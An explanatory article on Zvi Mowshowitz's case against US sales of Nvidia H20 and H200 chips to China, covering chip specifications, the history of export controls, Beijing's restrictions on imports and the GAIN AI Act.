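# Zvi Mowshowitz's case against selling Nvidia H20 and H200 chips to China

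## What are the H20 and H200, and how has US policy on selling them to China changed?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, publishes long weekly commentary on AI research, companies and politics. Two concerns shape his view of which chips American firms should be allowed to sell abroad: the United States' lead over China in AI, which he thinks rests largely on a bigger supply of chips, and the risk that advanced AI escapes human control. In 2025 he argued against letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in China and against allowing sales of the far stronger H200. He also opposed the campaign by Nvidia and the White House to stop the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority in buying such chips.

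### Compute, memory and software

Compute is the processing power available for building and running AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and Nvidia designs most of those. Its recent chip generations, from oldest to newest, are Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The H20, H100 and H200 are all Hopper chips. Only a few companies can manufacture these chips, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes factories, packaging plants and memory makers struggling to keep up with demand. The shortage matters to the dispute because selling a chip to one buyer often means another goes without.

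Developers use compute for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. Both need arithmetic and memory, but in very different proportions, and the argument about the H20 depends on that difference. The relevant memory is high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack right beside the processor. Its bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, largely determines the speed of inference.

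Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, its own software platform, and moving years of CUDA code to another maker's hardware is slow and irritating. A Chinese firm may therefore prefer a weakened Nvidia chip to a domestic one with equally good specifications.

### What the specifications show

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP: the operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. For the H20 the sum is 296 × 8 = 2,368. (Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 prints a rate twice as high, on the assumption that the chip can skip half the arithmetic when enough of a model's numbers are zero. The export rules count the lower rate.)

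| Chip | Peak operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B30A | about 7,500 (4-bit) | about 30,000 | about 144 GB | about 4 TB/s |

The B30A figures are estimates. Nvidia proposed this cut-down Blackwell chip for China in 2025 but published no data sheet. Press accounts at the time described the chip as half of a B300, the top Blackwell chip, so the table halves the B300's numbers.

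Since October 2023, chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for China. The H200 has more than three times that TPP, and the H20 has about half. A second test also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more can be controlled at quite a low density, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more are controlled at a density of 3.2. Nvidia clearly designed the H20 to stay under these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

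The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing performance but a fifth more memory bandwidth.

During inference, a language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and for every token the chip has to read all the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 GB. The H20 reads 4,000 GB per second, so it can read the whole model at most 57 times a second, compared with 48 for the H100 and 69 for the H200. For a single user, the H20 therefore has a higher maximum speed than the H100, which US rules kept out of China altogether. This advantage shrinks in a busy data centre, where operators process many users' requests together so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck again, as it does when the chip processes a long prompt.

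In training, by contrast, the chip applies each parameter it reads to thousands of tokens at a time, so speed depends almost entirely on the arithmetic rate. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 4.2 × 10²³ operations for the same 70-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens of text. If chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, a thousand H200s would finish in about 12 days and a thousand H20s in about 82. A buyer could close the gap with nearly seven times as many H20s, but would have to pay for them, power them and wire them together.

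The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic and beats both the H100 and the H20 in memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, though people in the debate usually round this to six.

### From the first controls to the revenue share

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, first required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. The rule covered only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but were otherwise little changed from the restricted chips. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by replacing the link-speed test with one for performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new rules.

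Under the same revision, a firm headquartered in China has needed a licence for such chips since 17 November 2023, even if it takes delivery in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this rule for exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Chinese firms could still largely rent time on chips owned by others for three more years.

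In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 exports. The chip was under every published threshold, so the government wrote to Nvidia directly and told it to apply for a licence. Nvidia told its investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, neither of which is included in the TPP measure.

The ban lasted three months. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* says the administration quietly reversed it in July, assuring Nvidia that it could ship H20s again. Mowshowitz opposed the reversal, chiefly because it would give China scarce compute. In August President Trump confirmed that, in return, Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and its rival AMD would pay the same share on a comparable chip.

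The arrangement led to few sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security holes in the H20 and discouraged domestic firms from buying it, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Beijing's reluctance mattered again, on a larger scale, once the more powerful H200 was on offer.

### The H200 decision and the January rule

Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October 2025. According to ABC News, Trump said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not the most advanced Blackwells. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. Mowshowitz thought this was a much worse mistake than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 is also a first-rate training chip.

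The announcement became law through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, which in practice meant refusing them. The new rule introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above the strongest chip it meant to allow. The B30A, at roughly 30,000, is still above the limit.

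An exporter has to meet a good many conditions to get the lenient review:

- The chip must already be on commercial sale in the United States, with enough supply that exports delay no American order.
- Making chips for China must not take factory capacity away from equal or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
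- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment, on American soil, before it leaves.

The supply conditions resemble the GAIN AI Act in spirit, although here the exporter certifies its own compliance and BIS keeps the discretion.

The government can collect the 25% because the rule's lenient review applies only to exports from the United States. Chips sent to China from anywhere else still face the presumption of denial. TSMC, the contract manufacturer, makes the H200 in Taiwan, so an H200 for a Chinese customer has to go to the United States first, where the laboratory tests it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the government charges a 25% import tariff before the chip leaves for China. An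 import tariff is also less likely to conflict with the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports.

### 2026: licences without many chips

The US government later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But the Chinese government was now restricting H200 imports because it wanted Chinese firms to depend less on American technology, even as those firms ran short of compute.

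Six months after the rule took effect, almost no H200s had been exported to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee on 14 July that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The "very small quantity" he described covered exports to Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

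Beijing relaxed its import controls slightly in August, when ByteDance and Tencent took the first H200 deliveries under Chinese licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance under its American licence at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten approved buyers had the same allowance, the US had cleared up to a million H200s. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most of the chips had to remain in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

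Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

Revenue of $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips, because it comes to $4,000 per chip and an H200 sells for tens of thousands. Earlier sales cannot explain the stockpile either, given Kessler's testimony less than two weeks before the quarter began. Nvidia had presumably not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or else the estimate is too high. The smaller deliveries match the revenue much better, since $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000, or 10,000 for each of eight companies.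 The 80,000 figure is probably more useful for judging how much compute China gained, though it is rough.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its guidance for the next quarter. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the forecast excludes all Chinese data-centre revenue. US permission had not lapsed, so the most likely explanations are Beijing's import limits, the political climate in Washington, or both.

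### The November rule on data centres abroad

That climate had changed quickly. One day before Kress spoke, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on renting chips in third countries, a gap in the 2023 controls. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It took effect on 19 November.

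The law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains the rule's main provision. An exporter needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The H200 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so the limit equals about 758 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule adds together data centres that share their workload over a network, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work among several sites. It also covers later changes of use, such as bringing in Chinese customers. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

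A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that dealers could divert them to China. Buyers with American parent companies are largely exempt. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists withdraws the January policy on the H200. At the end of the year, US policy therefore let a Chinese company apply to buy H200s for use in China but made it much harder for it to rent them in Singapore.

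Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months for the H200 licences. He resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November, after Trump intervened. Some investors hoped his return would revive the China business, but *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports signs that it may not. On the day he came back, Washington added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to its trade blacklist. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, warned readers not to expect looser American rules and called for self-reliance in chips. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised to investigate both Nvidia and the administration.

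Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his prepared remarks, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. By 5 December there had been no report of Nvidia resuming shipments to China.

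## Why did Mowshowitz oppose the return of H20 sales?

In *AI #125*, Mowshowitz called the administration's July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales to China again "a very large unforced error". In *AI #129*, Mowshowitz (2025) argued that the sale substantially weakened the American position, but he dismissed suggestions that it would doom America as hyperbole worthy of Nvidia. He also argued, citing the chip researcher Lennart Heim, that China had no ready substitute, because Huawei's 910C was worse than the H20 and China could not make it at scale.

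Much of what he wrote that summer, though, concerned the government's reasons.

### The inference about motive

The administration justified much of its AI policy by the need to beat China. Mowshowitz argued that no government with that aim would sell China the H20, so the real aim had to be something else, and he thought Nvidia's share of the chip market fit. His best evidence came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the US wanted to sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Mowshowitz replied that to sell that many, the US would have to meet China's need for compute and so give up its main advantage.

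The rest of his evidence is uneven. He took the administration's severe cuts to science funding as a sign that beating China was a low priority for it. He quoted an anonymous industry lobbyist who called the reversal a capitulation to Nvidia rather than to Chinese pressure. He also rejected the excuse that Nvidia would otherwise have to write off chips it had already made. Western firms would buy them, he argued, and if they did not, the government could use them for its own inference. He hinted at an explanation that he thought impolitic to state, so readers cannot assess it.

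The inference that officials did not want to beat China holds only if they agreed with Mowshowitz about how to do so. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, also favoured selling the chips, which Mowshowitz attributed to Thompson's disbelief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Someone who doesn't expect AGI, including an official, may sincerely think that the race is about chip sales. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that only Nvidia and AMD gain from exporting AI chips to China, but who benefits from a policy is only a clue to its motive.

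Lutnick also gave a different reason, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. He described the decision as part of trade negotiations over rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need and buy largely from China. Mowshowitz considered this the best available defence. He wrote that officials would at least have an argument if they admitted they had blundered into a position where they had to give way. He would still think the deal awful unless the minerals really gave China that much leverage, and catastrophic if it also covered later chips.

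The rare-earths motive probably deserves more weight than Mowshowitz gave it, since China had restricted exports of several rare earths in April 2025, the same month as the H20 ban. But it fits badly with Lutnick's other reason, because if selling H20s makes Chinese developers dependent on American chips, the sale benefits America and is hardly a concession to trade for minerals.

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, reconstructs a motive for allowing the sales that does not depend on Nvidia's profits. He argues that since 2022 American controls had targeted China's ability to develop frontier models but left it free to use AI throughout its economy, so banning an inference chip would signal to Beijing that Washington now meant to hold back Chinese growth in general. Beijing might respond with sabotage, tighter mineral controls or an earlier move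 on Taiwan. An official who believed that America was already winning might prefer not to provoke any of this. Leicht is unsure that the exports were wise. His account could explain the H20 decision, but it cannot explain the approval of the H200 five months later, because that chip can be used to train frontier models.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Lutnick's remark about addiction assumes that CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, keeps developers using Nvidia chips. As long as a Chinese firm can buy those chips, its engineers do not learn Huawei's tools or help fix them, so Huawei's chips remain unattractive even once they are fast enough.

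Mowshowitz replied that China was already putting all the money and talent it could into its own chip industry, and that its chipmakers could sell everything they made whether or not Nvidia was in the market. In *AI #131 Part 2*, at the end of August, he asked whether anyone seriously thought Huawei would cut production if America dropped its controls altogether. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that autumn, *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he put the effect of H20 sales on Chinese chip production at zero.

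American policy may have had more influence than that. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. But relaxing the controls would not necessarily slow that drive, and Rhodium too thinks the plan to keep China dependent on American chips clashes with Beijing's priorities.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese spending on American chips pays for American research, and that if China cannot buy those chips, the money goes to Chinese rivals. But as long as Chinese demand exceeds Chinese output, buyers who lose access to the H20 cannot all switch to Huawei. Scarcity does let Huawei charge more, so some of the money would still go there. It is doubtful that this money would produce many more chips, since Huawei is probably limited more by manufacturing capacity than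 by cash.

Neither reply refutes Leicht's version, because he too expects Chinese factories to expand at much the same rate whatever America exports. He thinks H20 sales delay the work of fitting Chinese models and software closely to Chinese chips, since firms will choose the better Nvidia chip for as long as they can get it. In return, China gets a few years of extra inference, which he does not think is worth much at present. His main doubt is that every H20 sold to China frees a comparable Huawei chip for export, where it would compete with American products.

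To answer Leicht, Mowshowitz also needs to show that there is little lock-in to begin with. He argued this in reply to Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who had compared AI chips and models to Intel processors and Windows, which reinforced each other for decades. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison fails because the parts of an AI system are modular. Good hardware runs everyone's models, a developer can switch code from one model to another in two minutes, and Anthropic moved away from Nvidia chips without much trouble. He conceded that switching costs needed better and more formal documentation.

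Anthropic is a favourable example because its chip suppliers were also its investors. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang says that Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic early and thereby locked it into their chips. A Chinese company with years of CUDA code and no such backer may find it harder to switch away from Nvidia.

### What Beijing did

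Most of these arguments depended on China buying the chips. In mid-August Mowshowitz wrote that the Chinese would have to "absolutely lose their minds" to turn them down, but by the end of the month he reported that they had turned them down. Lutnick may have contributed by boasting on CNBC that China would get only America's fourth-best chip. Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter on Chinese politics, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Beijing found his words insulting. In *AI #130*, Mowshowitz described America and China as "both self-sabotaging on chips".

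In September the Cyberspace Administration of China told the country's largest technology companies not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. The regulators had concluded that domestic chips now performed about as well as Nvidia's China models, according to the *Financial Times* report quoted in SNS's *The Reverse AI Tsunami Begins* (2025). SNS read the ban as a bargaining move to obtain better chips.

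Bishop proposed a test. If Washington approved a modified Blackwell chip and Chinese firms bought it in bulk, the refusal had been a ploy. If officials still discouraged purchases, Beijing meant what it said about self-reliance. Washington never approved that chip, but the H200 is a reasonable substitute. In December 2025 Marcus, in *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?*, relayed a report that Beijing was holding back on the H200 as well. A month later, The Information's *China Halts Nvidia H200 Chips, Discord's Confidential IPO File, AI Developer Platform* (2026) reported that China was halting orders to help domestic suppliers. Beijing finally granted import licences in August 2026, but only for a small part of what America had cleared. It therefore seems unlikely that the refusal was mainly a bluff.

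Chinese companies did not share their government's reluctance to import the chips. In *What is going on with H200 chip sales to China?* (May 2026), Fedasiuk described fights within the US and Chinese governments and suggested that Beijing might be about to "agree" to import chips that Chinese AI labs already wanted.

Lutnick's theory looks weakest, because Chinese developers cannot become addicted to chips that their government keeps out. Leicht had blamed Washington's policy reversals for the Chinese warnings and thought a firm commitment to exports might still repair the damage. The H200 approval was roughly such a commitment, but Beijing still kept most of the chips out.

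Beijing's refusal is also a problem for Mowshowitz's argument. If demand for Chinese chips was limitless anyway, Beijing had little reason to protect its chipmakers, yet it accepted a shortage of compute to do so. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H200 decision agrees with him that China will fund Huawei regardless, but explains the import limits as a way of preserving demand for domestic chips. Chinese officials evidently feared that firms with a choice would pick Nvidia and that this would hurt Huawei, which is close to the mechanism Leicht describes.

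Mowshowitz thinks Beijing made a mistake. He told The Cognitive Revolution that authoritarian governments are bad at listening, and that Washington had treated chip sales as the great prize for so long that Beijing came to believe it. He allowed for other motives, such as a negotiating tactic or a fear of spying devices. He may be right, but his argument assumes that Beijing judges well when it funds Huawei and badly when it protects Huawei's market.

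### Did Huang lie about the Chinese military?

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huang had said the US government need not worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips to improve its capabilities. "They simply can't rely on it," he said, because access could be "limited at any time". Mowshowitz wrote that Huang was lying, since the Chinese military already overwhelmingly used Nvidia chips. He cited as evidence a post by Ryan Fedasiuk, who said that he and colleagues at CSET had gone through 66,000 of the military's purchase records a few years earlier and found this to be the case.

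The study is almost certainly *Silicon Twist*, which Fedasiuk and two co-authors published in June 2022. They used public records of purchases by military units and state-owned defence companies in 2020. Few of those records named an AI chip. The researchers could identify 97 such chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia or three other American companies, and found no public order for a high-end Chinese one.

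The records are good evidence that the Chinese military bought American AI chips when it could. They are weaker evidence that it "overwhelmingly" uses Nvidia's, because they cover few chips and leave out secret purchases. They also predate the first chip controls, so they cannot show what the military has bought since.

Past purchases can't refute Huang's stated reason either, because he was making a claim about the future, that no army will build its plans on a supplier Washington can cut off. The H20 ban of April 2025 had just shown that this risk was real. But a ban stops only new deliveries. Chips already in a Chinese data centre keep working, so the military can use them for years without another shipment. Huang's reassurance was therefore poor. Calling it a lie would also require evidence that he knew it was false, and the closest Mowshowitz comes to that is Fedasiuk's complaint that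 Nvidia had done nothing about the findings at the time.

Huang's reasoning also weakens Lutnick's. If China's military won't rely on a supplier that America can cut off, Chinese planners have the same reason to keep Chinese technology companies from relying on it.

### The legality of the 15% share

Mowshowitz called the arrangement blatantly unconstitutional. He opened his August post with the Export Clause in Article I of the US Constitution, which reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." He cited *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), in which a unanimous Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports, set at 0.125% of the cargo's value. The government defended the charge as a fee for using the harbour, but the Court held that a genuine fee must roughly match the services an exporter receives, which a percentage of the cargo's value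 does not.

By that standard the 15% looks like a tax, since a share of revenue has no connection with the cost of processing a licence. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20 deal quotes Trump as saying that he had asked Nvidia to pay in return for releasing the chip. Congress had also prohibited fees for export licence applications in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the payment also had a statutory problem.

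The government could answer that Nvidia agreed to pay and that no law imposed the charge, though a company that cannot sell without a licence has little freedom to decline. A better defence is that TSMC made the H20 in Taiwan, and a chip that goes straight from there to China has arguably never been "exported from any State". TBPN's *Aaron Ginn* (2025) summarises Ginn, whose company is an Nvidia partner, as arguing that the deal avoided the constitutional ban by working through licensing with equipment makers instead of direct chip sales. That might change who pays, but they would still be paying for permission to export.

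Thompson, who also thought the payment unconstitutional, pointed out that there might be nobody to challenge it. Nvidia, which had the clearest right to sue, had the least reason to do so. No court appears to have ruled on whether the payment is constitutional. Nvidia told investors in late August 2025 that the government had not yet published a regulation implementing the 15% payment, which would have come to only about $7.5 million on the following quarter's H20 sales. The administration later chose an import tariff for the H200, which suggests that its lawyers saw the legal problem.

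Mowshowitz quoted the economist Adam Ozimek, who objected to the tariff by asking how a tax would reduce the danger if selling the chip endangers national security.

### Safety advocates and China hawks

Mowshowitz had long ago concluded that the administration did not share his fear of losing control of AI. Export controls were one policy that both he and the China hawks could support. The hawks wanted them to keep America ahead, and he also thought they improved humanity's chances of survival. He wrote in July that the government had mostly discarded his own concerns in the name of national security, but "our interests aligned sufficiently that I could work with that for now".

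He thought the H20 reversal broke that bargain because the government was now sacrificing national security as well as safety. He quoted Bogdan Ionut Cirstea's bleaker conclusion that careful analysis will do little to help people who hope to reduce extinction risk by controlling compute if American officials use motivated reasoning to justify whatever they have already chosen.

The overlap continued outside the White House. CSET reported that members of both parties in Congress immediately criticized the reversal, and the next chip export bill Mowshowitz defended had China hawks among its supporters.

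## Why did he object to the campaign against the GAIN AI Act?

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia and the White House tried to stop it. Mowshowitz supported the bill because he hoped it would block exports that the White House might otherwise allow.

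### What he wrote about the bill

He wrote much more about the exports than about the bill. The chip section of *AI #132 Part 2*, his weekly post from early September, doesn't mention the bill, but it does attack David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who led the opposition to it. Sacks had said that Chinese chips would soon compete with American ones worldwide. Mowshowitz wrote that on AI there was "essentially zero difference between David Sacks and a paid lobbyist for Nvidia".

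His most direct comment came at the end of October, on the eve of Trump's meeting with Xi, in *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*. He wrote that Congress was trying to force the bill through to prevent sales like that of the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip. If the White House wanted to argue that the bill was unnecessary, he wrote, "this is the time to make that case". He presumably meant that officials could do so by refusing to sell the B30A. The post's warmest praise for the bill is a quotation from Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who wrote that American chips should go to American companies.

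Mowshowitz mentions the bill once more in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, from December. He gives eight possible explanations for why Nvidia's shares barely rose on the news that it could sell H200s to China, one of which is that "the GAIN Act or similar" might prevent the sales in practice.

### What a chipmaker had to certify

The Congressional Record's text of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) is the September amendment. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country outside three lists of favoured countries. For China and other countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, the exporter also had to certify that:

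- it had published the price and quantity of the planned sale, given American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms, and preferred any who did;
- it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

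Without this certificate, BIS had to refuse the licence. The same conditions applied to sales to any country that US intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility. Djibouti, which has a Chinese naval base, would probably have been covered.

The bill defined advanced chips partly by limits taken from the 2023 rules, and the H20 stays under those limits. But the definition also covered any chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second or more, including the H20.

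The backlog condition was stricter than the right of first refusal because a backlog of orders for a comparable chip would stop the sale even if no American company wanted the particular chips on offer. The amendment also included a non-binding "sense of Congress" that BIS should deny licences for all chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a standalone version in November. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) left out the declaration about denying licences and covered only chips designed or marketed for data centres. It applied to a fixed list of countries, plus Hong Kong and Macau, and, like the 2023 controls, to foreign subsidiaries of companies based there.

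This version also counted an American order as backlog only if it specified quantity, price and delivery time, and if the chipmaker could not fill it within "commercially standard" lead times. The lead-time condition could be a large loophole. If every customer waits a year for Blackwell chips, a year may be the standard lead time, and Nvidia could then certify during a shortage that it had no backlog.

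The standalone bill also included an exemption that would benefit American cloud companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centres in unlisted countries without the licences that existing rules required. To qualify, a company had to keep most of its computing power in the United States, meet security standards and limit ownership from the listed countries to 10%. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced on 31 October, has the same exemption and differs mostly in details, such as allowing 15 days for first refusal instead of 15 business days.

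### Does a chip for China cost an American buyer one?

The case for the GAIN AI Act depended on chips being scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers, most likely American ones.

Mowshowitz argued that selling either the H20 or the H200 to China uses supply that could go to Western buyers. In late August 2025 he quoted Ben Thompson's point that as long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia's sales depend on how many chips it can make. He found it strange that Nvidia would choose to make inferior, less profitable chips for China when it could make better ones for the West. In December, after summarising an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, he wrote that whenever a factory makes an H200 for China, it could have made a chip for America, or Nvidia could have sold that H200 to America.

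Those alternatives involve different amounts of computing power. Suppose Nvidia makes 20 H200s for China, with a combined TPP of about 317,000. A B300, the top Blackwell chip, has roughly twice the silicon and memory of an H200, so the same materials might have made ten B300s, with a combined TPP of about 600,000.

| Without the sale to China | China gains (TPP) | US loses (TPP) | Effect of the bill |
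|---|---|---|---|
| Americans buy the 20 H200s | 317,000 | 317,000 | Americans get first refusal |
| Nvidia makes 10 B300s for Americans | 317,000 | about 600,000 | Nvidia cannot certify |
| Nvidia makes nothing, and no American wants the H200s | 317,000 | 0 | The sale can go ahead if BIS grants a licence |

In the second case the United States loses almost twice as much as China gains. This ratio exaggerates the difference for many uses, because the B300's rating counts 4-bit arithmetic, for which the H200 has no hardware. On 8-bit work a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so the American loss would be only slightly larger than the Chinese gain. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that some analysts fear such a net American loss.

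The third case requires more than separate production lines, because an American company might still want the H200s even if making them used no factory capacity or memory that Blackwell chips needed. Some competition for capacity is likely anyway, since both generations use closely related TSMC processes and the same broad type of high-bandwidth memory. The overlap is incomplete because Blackwell needs a newer form of packaging, and it should shrink as Nvidia moves production to Rubin.

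Mowshowitz noted some evidence that fits his argument poorly. Selling many chips to China should hurt Nvidia's American customers, but the rest of the Nasdaq didn't react when Trump announced the H200 decision. He suggested that investors expected few sales or had already priced them in, and he doubted that markets fully price such things. Investors may also have believed American customers would lose very little.

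Mowshowitz most wanted to prevent China from gaining compute. It gains just as much in the third case as in the others, but the bill would let BIS approve the sale. The bill would therefore have served his purpose only while chips were scarce.

### The case against the bill

Nvidia said in a statement that its sales to the rest of the world do not deprive American customers of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*.

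Huang had made that harder to believe. On an earnings call in late August, he said the "buzz" was that everything was sold out, including the H100 and H200, and that AI start-ups were scrambling for capacity. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Nvidia later walked this back by distinguishing chip sales from cloud rentals. The distinction is reasonable, because a cloud company can rent out every H200 it owns while Nvidia still has more to sell. But if start-ups cannot find chips to rent, cloud companies have good reason to buy more.

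If Nvidia's denial was accurate, the company could have signed the certificate honestly and kept selling to China. Each sale would still have waited at least three weeks, and Nvidia would have risked penalties for misrepresentation when it certified what it could foresee about its supply. These are fair objections to the procedure, but much weaker than the claim that the bill would cripple American chipmakers.

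The White House argued that giving US buyers first refusal would burden foreign buyers and push them towards other suppliers, particularly Chinese ones, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* says the administration also feared the bill would conflict with its recent deals to sell chips to China. Sacks urged Senate Republicans to remove the bill from the NDAA.

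Mowshowitz gave an answer in his December post, although he did not direct it at the bill. He accepted that selling complete American systems to a country like Saudi Arabia had some logic, because it might otherwise buy Chinese chips and run Chinese models on them. He thought selling chips to China itself made no sense on those grounds, because Chinese companies would use them to train and run Chinese models, and could then spare more of their own chips for export. The bill largely matched this distinction. Its first-refusal rule did not apply to ordinary sales to Saudi Arabia, though the September amendment's wider licence requirement might have.

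CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* compares the bill to the Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration regulation that would have limited chip exports to most of the world and that the Trump administration scrapped. The comparison suits the September amendment better than the November bill, which dropped the near-worldwide licence requirement. CSIS also objects that the bill would restrict older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The H20 is one of these chips, but older chips can still be scarce. Mowshowitz concluded "We are being played" after quoting Thompson on demand for the H20. Thompson had assumed nobody outside China would want H20s, but several people told him that other customers would gladly have bought them for inference at the Chinese price and that Nvidia had refused to sell.

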